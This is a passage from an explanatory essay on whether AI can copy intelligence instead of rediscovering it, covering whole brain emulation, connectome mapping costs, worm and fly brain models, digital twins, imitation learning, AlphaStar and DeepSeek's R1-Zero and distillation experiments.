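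Gershman doubts the NeuroAI paper's claim that neuroscience has long been "an essential driver of progress" in AI, and the history supports him on most of the cases here. But the paper's proposal doesn't depend on that claim. Even if borrowing from the brain has a poor record in vision and games, we could still learn from animals about controlling a body. The HRM results don't test the proposal, because they come from puzzles and text. They are a reason, though, to remove the biological part of any future design and measure how much performance drops before crediting the brain.

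The proposal has a stronger case on energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large AI system needs vastly more. Gershman agrees that biology can guide engineers here, and mentions chips that communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do, and use far less power. Most engineers have had more convenient options and little reason to save energy. When Harvard set up an institute to study natural and artificial intelligence together, Gershman suggested that its directors limit its computers to the wattage of a light bulb, but they did not take up the idea.

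## Can a brain be copied by scanning and simulating it?

Engineers who borrow a principle from the brain have to guess which principle matters. Whole brain emulation avoids this guess by copying everything that might matter, but researchers have to scan a whole brain and work out how all its parts behave before they can run the model.

### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, sets out what emulating a brain would require. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces some properties of a system, often only its outward results, from an emulation, which reproduces all the relevant properties, including the internal chain of causes. For example, a new game that looks like Donkey Kong imitates one result of the old console, but a reproduction of the console's processor can run every cartridge ever made for it.

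The roadmap's central hypothesis is that an emulator needs only a database of the brain's small parts and connections, along with the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Under this hypothesis, it does not need a theory of why a piece of cortex is organized as it is. It is not yet known how small the parts must be, and the roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
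|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and the changing state of their connections |
| 5 | The electrical state of each cell: ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of signaling chemicals as well |
| 7 to 9 | Proteins and gene activity, how proteins combine, and where they sit in the cell |
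| 10 | The positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Further down the table, simulations need more computing power. They also need less insight from the modeler, because physicists understand molecules far better than neuroscientists understand brain regions. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. They thought this would require imaging the brain at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. A human brain contains about 10²¹ blocks of that size.

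The plan works only if the brain has a level below which the details stop mattering, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property. A program runs the same way whatever the exact currents in the transistors, so an emulator can ignore the currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, as did Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on the physical quirks of one chip. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge.

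Sandberg and Bostrom also rank degrees of success. A complete scan is only a milestone toward a working model. The model might first produce brain-like activity, such as states that resemble sleep and waking. A better one would show the full range of human behavior and learning, and the best would be recognizable as one individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. Someone who wants emulation only as a way to human intelligence needs the learning but not the individual's memories.

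### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and use software to follow each neuron from slice to slice. The software makes mistakes, such as joining two neurons that only touch, so people have to proofread its output.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of progress and reports that complete brain maps exist only for small animals. Researchers have about ten datasets for the worm *C. elegans* and finished maps for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The whole mouse brain is more than 400 cubic millimeters.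 The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole.

According to a short summary published with the review, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the cost of mapping was about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and is heading toward $1 by 2030. Estimates for mapping a mouse brain differ greatly. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who also worked on the review, compares his 2026 estimate with one the Wellcome Trust published in 2023. The last column of the table gives each total divided by the number of neurons.

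| Map | Estimated total | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | about $5 million | $16,000 |
| Mouse, Wellcome 2023 | $7.2 to $21.3 billion | $100 to $300 |
| Mouse, Schons 2026 | about $100 million | $1.40 |
| Human, at the price projected for 2030 | about $86 billion | $1 |

Wellcome expected imaging to cost $200 to $300 million, with twenty electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons thinks five years and $100 million could now be enough. He relies on a gel that swells tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give each neuron its own color, and PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons and corrects the errors.

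His figure depends heavily on how much human work remains. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours. Software can handle this by running in many copies. But if a person has to attend to it throughout, wages of $20 an hour would come to $130 million, more than the entire budget.

Applying one animal's cost per neuron to another can also be misleading. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but about 10,000 times the volume, so it has about twenty times as much tissue to photograph per neuron. In the human sample, expert reviewers spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, so a complete map won't be feasible until software does nearly all of this work.

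### Finding out how the parts behave

A wiring map is made from dead tissue and shows where neurons meet, but not how strongly one drives another or how each responds. Researchers learn this by recording living neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has yet recorded a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half of the worm's neurons. The usual method makes active neurons glow and takes 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to catch individual firings. Recordings last minutes or hours, and the animal's head generally has to stay fixed.

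The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* summary therefore identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. Capacity for collecting data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a five-hundredfold increase, the step from a fly's neuron count to a mouse's, would take almost four decades. The summary is partly an appeal for funding, which is a reason to stress a problem that money can solve, but the computing estimates support its conclusion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would need one or two terabytes of memory and up to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which existing supercomputers can supply many times over. They estimate that a human brain would need one to three petabytes and about 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is much harder to supply, though large AI companies buy computers on this scale.

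The hardest thing to measure is how connections change with experience. The methods that show a synapse clearly destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to compare the same synapse before and after a week of learning. Most brain models therefore keep the connection strengths fixed. A fixed copy of a physicist's brain might think like the physicist for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories. If the rare thing evolution found was a learning algorithm, a copy that cannot learn would not include it.

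### The worm

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the connectome of the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has built an emulation that convincingly behaves like the worm.

Neurons also influence one another without being wired together. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs in all. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. Some of these effects arrived in less than a second, too fast for a modeler to ignore them as slow background changes. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous neural activity better than the wiring did. A copy based only on the connectome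 would therefore lack information that the worm's behavior depends on.

The most complete worm model so far, BAAIWorm, came from Beijing in 2024. It connects 136 simulated neurons to simulated muscles in a simulated fluid, and the body wriggles toward food. The worm's movements change what it senses, which closes the loop between brain, body and surroundings, as the roadmap requires. But its connection strengths are fixed. The modelers also tuned it so that its neurons behaved like those of worms in general, rather than copying any one worm.

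Attempts to emulate the worm are weaker evidence about larger brains than they seem. Few researchers have worked on the problem, and most of the worm's neurons pass on graded signals instead of firing, which makes them harder to model in some ways than a fly's neurons. But the attempts do show that a connectome alone is not enough to emulate a brain.

### Two models of the fly

Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built a model of the fly brain in 2024 using almost nothing but its wiring. The model has more than 125,000 neurons, which all follow the same simple equation. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, with the total leaking away over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical that a neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbors.

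The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They then used light to activate neurons identified with the model in real flies. The flies' responses largely matched the predictions, both for feeding and for the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. This is the best evidence so far that a copy can leave out much of the biology, since the model ignores many of the differences between real neurons. However, feeding and grooming are short reflexes that run from a sense organ to a muscle. The model has no activity until it is stimulated, and it does not learn. The review's favorable account of the model is not independent, because Shiu co-wrote the review and holds a stake in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation.

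Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They knew how 64 types of cell were wired together but not how each type responds. They gave all cells of the same type the same unknown settings, which left a little over 700 numbers to find. They then trained the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity from flies. Its simulated cells still behaved like the real ones in 26 earlier studies.

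So a connectome can make up for missing recordings if researchers know what the circuit is for. That is encouraging for copying, but this method needs some of the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. It works for motion detection because researchers could name the task and score the network on it, which nobody can yet do for most of the human cortex.

A brain model also needs a body, and the body can easily make a demonstration look better than it is. Researchers already have simulated fly bodies with walking programs. If a brain model only sends such a body commands to walk, turn or groom, the walking program produces the leg movements, and a lifelike video is little evidence that the connectome produces the behavior. A better test would be to shuffle the model's connections at random and see whether the behavior disappears, and to compare the model's movements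 with those of real flies in situations the builders had not used for tuning.

### Larger simulations

In 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that the simulation has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and claims that it "behaves like a real one". Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who co-wrote the 2025 review, called it a technical milestone that gives confidence in larger models.

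The run shows that computers can handle a detailed model of this size, but not that the model matches the cortex of any real mouse. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the team built the connections from databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions. Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal emulation as one that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate synaptic map, includes the different types of cell and runs at the timescale on which neurons fire. The Fugaku model has detailed cells, but it covers only about a seventh of the mouse's 70 million neurons and lacks an accurate synaptic map.

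A larger run shows the same gap more clearly. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. According to the Asimov Press essay, the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time, which would take ten hours. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one person's brain, a million times coarser than a single cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than real neurons have. They matched the number of neurons but had to guess most of what makes one brain different from another. Shiu's model of the fly has about 700,000 times fewer neurons, but it has passed tests that have never been run on the Fudan model.

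### Is emulation possible without understanding?

Hanson, who took part in the Oxford workshop, had argued in a 1994 essay that people could copy a brain without understanding it. He compared this to running an old program on a new computer by emulating the old machine, which requires no knowledge of how the program works. For a brain, researchers would need to know only how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and how the cells connect.

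Byrnes attributes this view to Hanson and to David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad who once worked on emulating the worm, though he warns that he may be misreading them. The attribution fits what Hanson wrote. Byrnes himself thinks the approach won't work, and in 2023 he collected eight examples to explain why.

The clearest example concerns breastfeeding. When a baby suckles, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus fires in unison every few minutes and releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. As with the rhythm of the crab's stomach, a programmer could easily imitate the pulses. But the neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others spent decades looking for a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of the individual neurons, even though these neurons are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew what they were trying to reproduce. The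 model they reached in 2008 included chemicals released from the neurons' dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

In another example, an animal that becomes sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that taste, but not if the sickness comes within seconds or after several days. Two chemical processes in the cortex seem to explain this. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one lasts about three hours and the other about eight. A researcher who recorded these neurons for a few seconds at a time could not make sense of their behavior, because it depends on what the animal ate earlier. Other examples include receptors that set off long chains of reactions inside a cell, and a junction in the thalamus where three neurons meet and one of them sends signals through its dendrites.

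Byrnes draws two lessons from these cases. The first is that the brain may contain as many strange kinds of part as kinds of circuit, so describing the parts may be no easier than understanding the circuits. He estimates that the small human genome leaves room for at most a few thousand distinct circuits. But the genome also limits the kinds of part, so either number could be larger. Biologists have sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,000 types, which supports Byrnes's view. However, Shiu's model treated all of those types alike and still predicted how flies feed.

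The second lesson is about finding mistakes, and the problem it raises is harder to solve. Suppose an emulation of a human brain runs but produces only noise. Researchers who understood what each region is for could test the regions separately to find the broken one. With only a parts list, they would know that at least one of a great many measurements was wrong or missing, but not which. They could shorten the search by recording a living animal's brain region by region and comparing each recording with the model, but nobody yet has such recordings for any whole brain.

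Sandberg and Bostrom's position lies between the two. They expect that people building an emulation will need a broad understanding of many low-level processes, and enough knowledge of higher-level ones to test the model and choose what to measure. They deny only that anyone needs a theory of how the whole brain produces intelligence. Their levels 5 and 6 would also cover some of the chemistry in Byrnes's examples, but would require a great deal of measurement. The disagreement is therefore about how much understanding is needed, and Byrnes thinks it is nearly all of what matters. In support, he cites Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and longtime advocate of emulation who also attended the 2007 workshop. Byrnes reads him as expecting an understanding of the brain to come before emulation.

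If that is right, partial success would produce brain-like AI before it produced an emulated person. A researcher who understood the cortex's learning algorithm well enough to repair an emulation could also write the algorithm as an ordinary program and train it from scratch, without scanning anyone's brain. Byrnes thinks that any period with emulations but without this kind of AI would last a couple of years at most. He regrets this because he worries about AI that nobody can control. An opaque copy of a kind and clever person, which breaks if anyone tampers with it, seems to him much safer than an algorithm that anyone could enlarge tenfold and give new goals.

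Byrnes and the people he disagrees with still want the same first step, a human connectome. The project would yield either the brain's algorithm or a machine that runs it, and either would be enough for copying the brain to replace evolution's search. However, finding the right measurements could take a very long time.

### Whether it would come in time

Schons optimistically guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He allows that the cost could be ten times higher, and that the work could take another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for humans. Emulations of smaller brains should come sooner. The review's summary estimates that a project for an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and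 considers success within a decade plausible.

A 2026 assessment examined whether emulation could arrive early enough to help people manage advanced AI, and concluded that human-level AI would almost certainly come first. Even with that AI's help, an emulation would take roughly another year, because much of the work is physical. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them. Researchers would also have to scan and test at least one mouse brain, then spend two to four months on the human scan, which destroys the brain.

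Running the emulation would also be expensive. The assessment estimates that the state of all the synapses fills three to five petabytes, which requires 10,000 to 40,000 of the H100 chips that AI companies use. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for a mind that thinks at one to five times human speed. With the middle figure of 20,000 chips, an hour of the emulated person's thought costs 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a highly paid professional's time. These numbers are rough, and some came from calculations done with an AI system. Chips will get cheaper before the 2040s, but that helps ordinary AI as much as emulation.

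Emulation is attractive because engineers can copy the whole brain without working out which details matter. It takes so much computation for the same reason, since the computer must also simulate the details that don't matter. Engineers could train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, but it is unclear whether the imitation would stay accurate over months of thinking and learning.

### Digital twins

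Some projects reproduce a brain's measured activity without copying its parts, and the resulting models are often called digital twins. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, describes one from Stanford, a network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice until it could predict how the neurons there would respond to images. Scientists can run experiments on the network that would be slow to do on animals.

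Digital twins of human brains are much coarser. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models fitted to brain scans of 6,986 people, with just 90 regions per model. In tests on 2,018 of these people, a personal model matched the scans 12% better on average than a model of the person's group. But different mechanisms can produce the same scan, so a good match does not show which one a brain uses.

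Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue in a 2026 review that measurement is the limiting factor here too. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, they reserve the word "twin" for a model of one living person that keeps changing as new measurements arrive. An earlier review of human digital twins across medicine found that only 18 of 149 studies described twins that were personalized, kept up to date and able to predict.

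Stanford announced a much larger attempt on 2 November 2026, with donations from Mark and Mary Stevens and Clara Wu Tsai, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Neuroscience News*. The institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes plans for ten rounds of experiments, each on a different kind of mental activity. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The researchers record them with two scanners, one after the other. A powerful MRI machine shows where brain activity occurs, and sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields show when.

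The team will collect data for five years and train a single predictive model on it. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that questions remain about whether this is feasible and what it would be good for. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether networks that predict brain responses help anyone understand the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). For copying intelligence, the greater limitation is that the scanners average over thousands of neurons, so the model cannot contain a person's wiring. It will learn from how brains respond to sights and sounds, which makes it more like a language model trained on human writing than an emulation.

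## How does training on human data stand in for the search that evolution did?

Although a brain is very hard to read, much of what it produces is easy to read. People write so that others can understand them, and much of their writing is already stored in computer files. They have also recorded their actions, such as the moves in a game or the steering of a car. A copier can therefore read this output with almost no effort.

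Text contains regularities that people discovered with the brain's learning algorithm, or that follow from the way people are, though it doesn't describe the algorithm itself. A model trained to predict text learns many of these regularities at the start, so it doesn't have to find them by trial and error.

### Predicting the next word

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Engineers collect text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty.

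Suppose the passage is "The capital of Portugal is" and the next word is "Lisbon". A network with random weights spreads its probability about evenly, so "Lisbon" gets a 1 in 100,000 chance and the penalty is log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. A network that has learned that a place name comes next might give "Lisbon" a 1 in 1,000 chance, for a penalty of 10 bits. If it has also learned which cities are Portuguese, the chance might be 1 in 20 and the penalty 4.3 bits. A network that has learned the fact itself might give "Lisbon" a 90% chance, for a penalty of 0.15 bits. Grammar and geography both lower the penalty, so training strengthens the weights that capture them without anyone specifying what to teach.

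Some text is hard to predict without doing part of the writer's work. For example, in almost any reliable text, the number after "17 × 24 =" is 408. No network can memorize every product, so eventually it can reduce its prediction error further only by learning to multiply. Whether a network that predicts well also has the ability that produced the text is a separate question.

Pretraining doesn't require people to write out correct answers, because the correct answer is the next token in the text, so engineers can use enormous amounts of text. The company DeepSeek pretrained its model V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). If a token is three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 84,000 years to read it all.

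### Why trial and reward gets stuck

Reinforcement learning can work without human examples, but only if the learner sometimes succeeds. Suppose a task takes 20 steps. At each step, one of ten possible actions is right, and the learner is rewarded only if it gets all 20 right. A learner that acts at random succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts. At a million attempts a second, it would wait about three million years for its first reward. Until then it has nothing to learn from, because the task, like the ten-dial lock, gives no sign of partial progress.

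A demonstration turns this into 20 separate lessons, each giving the right action for one situation. The learner doesn't have to copy perfectly to benefit, as the table shows.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average attempts per success on all 20 |
|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 10²⁰ |
| 50% | about 1 million |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 95% | 3 |

So the imitation only has to be good enough for the learner to start earning rewards. Reinforcement learning can then improve the learner without further examples. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists avoiding this blind exploration as one reason engineers often prefer imitation. Another is that showing a robot how to grasp an object can be simpler than defining a reward for grasping. At each hard step, natural selection was like the random learner in the top row, because it had nobody to copy.

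Demonstrations help much less when rewards are common from the start. In the board game Go, a program can play against itself, and one side wins every game however badly both play. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, started with random moves. Within a day it was beating a network of the same design that DeepMind had trained on human experts' games.

### How small mistakes add up

Imitation learning in its simplest form trains a system on pairs of what a demonstrator saw and what they did. It works well as long as the system meets the situations the demonstrator met, but the system's own actions determine what it meets next. For example, recordings of a careful driver mostly show the middle of the road. If the system drifts toward the edge, it reaches a place that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

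In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how quickly an imitator's mistakes can add up. Let e be the chance that the learner chooses wrongly in a situation the demonstrator would meet, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the learner would make about eT of them. If one mistake instead throws it off course for good, every later step is wrong too. When eT is small, the first mistake is about equally likely to come at any step, so on average it ruins half the task, and the expected number of wrong steps is about eT × T/2, or eT²/2. Ross and Bagnell proved that the learner is expected to make at most eT² more wrong steps than the demonstrator, and that on some tasks the number does grow with the square of T.

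With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the numbers are as follows.

| Steps | Mistakes if each one is harmless to later steps | Mistakes if the learner never recovers | Upper limit, eT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

A learner that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore get more than a third of a long task wrong.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The program learned to copy a human expert's steering based on the picture on the screen. It fell off the track just as often when it trained on more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of getting back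 to the middle.

To fix this, they had the program drive a lap in each round, and the expert supplied the correct steering for each picture the program saw. The researchers added these corrections to the earlier data and retrained the program on everything before the next round. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 pictures each, the program no longer fell off the track. They called the method DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

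A second test used *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a learner trained only on its games had no examples of Mario standing right against one and often got stuck there. With DAgger, the learner got stuck during training, received the right action for that situation, and learned to get free.

With DAgger, a learner makes roughly ueT extra mistakes, where e is its error rate per step, T is the number of steps, and u is the most mistakes one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can always recover within about five steps, u is about 5, so a task of 1,000 steps with a 0.1% error rate leads to about 5 extra mistakes instead of several hundred. But DAgger needs an expert to correct the learner in whatever situations it gets into, and nobody could do that for every sentence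 a language model writes.

Errors could also compound in language models, since a model writes one token at a time and each token becomes part of the passage from which it predicts the next. Yet language models write long passages without becoming incoherent, and Foster and colleagues offer part of the explanation. They studied learners trained with the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, which is very large when the learner gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator did. With this penalty, the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to T, the number of steps, instead of T². This holds if the learner can represent the demonstrator's behavior, uses one rule for all the steps, and copies someone who always does the same thing in the same situation.

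Writers don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators vary in this way, error that grows with the square of T can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. But in their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the available reward, did not grow with the length of the task. Simplified tests on language mostly gave the same result, though less clearly. The error in the table is therefore a real danger for imitation, but its size depends on the task and the training method.

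### StarCraft with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, is a good test of how much human records contribute. It plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. To win, a player must destroy the opponent's buildings, which takes thousands of actions. Two players acting at random would rarely finish a game, so a beginner playing against itself would not get the steady rewards it gets in Go.

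DeepMind first trained its system to imitate human players. The review *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes the data as 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. Further training on a smaller set from players rated above 6,200 raised the win rate against the game's strongest ordinary built-in opponent by 9 percentage points. According to DeepMind (2019), an early version trained only by imitation beat that opponent in 95% of games.

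Reinforcement learning came next, with a large group of AlphaStar agents playing against one another. DeepMind (2019) started this stage only with agents that had already learned from human games, and it continued to use the human records during the stage. The program was penalized for departing too far from what people did in similar situations. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it also received a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player put up buildings. The summary covered the player's first 20 buildings and units, so it steered AlphaStar toward sensible openings, when there is little fighting to show whether a choice was good.

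The agent that learned only by imitation reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players but only a little above the weakest people in the original set of recordings. The full system reached between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and ranked above 99.8% of players. Small errors adding up over a long game could explain the imitation agent's lower rating, though nobody has shown that they are the cause.

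DeepMind also trained agents without any human data, and they ended up far weaker than the agents trained with it. With a fixed amount of training, the human games brought the program to a level from which it could improve by trial and reward. More computation, or rewards for partial progress, might have closed some of the gap, so the result doesn't prove that a program can't learn StarCraft from nothing.

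### Learning to reason without examples

In early 2025 DeepSeek reported an experiment that seems to show the opposite. Its researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning might limit what a model could discover, so they trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. They gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer's score r became an advantage A:

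A = (r − average score of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (A second part of the reward checked only the layout of the answer.)

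In each of 10,400 training rounds, R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although no one had shown it how during this stage.

The formula shows why this could not have worked starting from random weights. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the average score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness. This would happen on every question, because a network with random weights could not even write readable sentences. R1-Zero started from V3, which had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and was right 15.6% of the time. A model with that chance of solving a problem gets at least one of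 16 answers right about 93% of the time.

Guo and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. They say that the pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many examples of reasoning, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' skill. To test whether the reasoning had come from such models, the researchers repeated the experiment on a model with 7 billion weights, released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version trained to follow instructions. This is good evidence that R1-Zero's reasoning did not depend on imitating other reasoning models. The smaller model had also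 learned from human text, so the experiment does not show that such text is unimportant.

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried the method on other small models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The 7-billion-weight model that did improve was specialized in mathematics, which suggests that a model's initial knowledge matters as well as its size, though the experiments may have differed in other ways.

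Human examples did not always help. For the final model, R1, the researchers first trained V3 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. An intermediate version followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME problems, well below R1-Zero. Further training raised the score to 79.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute the intermediate version's lower score to the small number of examples. They also note that human solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a learner needs. The kart driver's laps had the same fault, since an expert who rarely goes wrong rarely demonstrates a recovery. R1-Zero worked on its own answers, so it could learn to correct its own mistakes, as the kart program did, though it learned from a checker's verdict instead of an expert's advice.

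### Teaching against discovering

DeepSeek then compared copying and searching more directly. It trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy went through more than 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. The other learned by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It trained on 800,000 examples that R1 had generated and had no reinforcement learning of its own. The table gives the percentage of questions each copy answered correctly.

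| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Both copies were the same size and had the same pretraining, so the comparison isolates what teaching adds. The taught copy scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn this way on their own and may still not match a taught one. R1 had already done the searching for the taught model, using computing power that the table doesn't include.

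Distillation is also limited because it needs a trained model to copy. Someone first had to train R1, which has 671 billion weights, about twenty times as many as its student. Guo and colleagues expect that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Culture as a second search

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, compares human history to distillation. He points out that in most species, what an animal learns in its lifetime dies with it, and only genes pass to the next generation. People pass on part of what they have learned, so each generation starts with better "training data" than the one before. The DeepSeek comparison is a small version of this, in which one learner found things out for itself and another learned from a predecessor's results.

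Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates how much faster culture advances than biological evolution. If a brain updates on experience twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection updates the species' genes once. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in culture, that leaves about 120,000 updates per generation, which Pope rounds to a speedup of about 100,000 times.

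The estimate is very rough. Pope chose the figure of one in ten thousand for illustration, and at one in ten million the factor would be about 120. He also counts a generation of natural selection as a single update, although selection acts on many genes at once across a whole population. He thinks one update in a brain is probably worth more than one generation of selection, but nobody has a good way to compare them. The direction of the estimate is easier to accept than its size, because human genes have changed little in the past five thousand years while human knowledge has changed enormously.

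If Pope is right, then much of what people call human intelligence came from a cultural search, and text records the results. People wrote numbers for thousands of years before mathematicians in India developed the decimal system with a zero, which children now learn in a few years of school. A language model learns the system from text, along with algebra and the periodic table, without having to rediscover them. Part of the record has also gone through a kind of selection, since people copied and taught what they found useful, but the web holds a great deal that nobody checked.

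Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in a 2025 *Science* article that people should think of large AI models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than mainly as intelligent agents. Such technologies let people use information that many others have gathered. On this account, a language model is a new way to access what humanity already knows, so training on human data copies the products of culture rather than those of evolution.

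Their account fits pretraining better than it fits the later training that produced R1-Zero. In that training, V3 went from 15.6% to 77.9% by attempting mathematics problems, without any new human text, and a library doesn't improve that way. Farrell and his colleagues could reply that the model only learned to make better use of methods already in its training data. That may be true, and the improvement did depend on questions and answers that people supplied. But print and markets don't by themselves learn which methods work by trying them, so the comparison leaves out part of what these systems are.

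### Where evolution's work comes in

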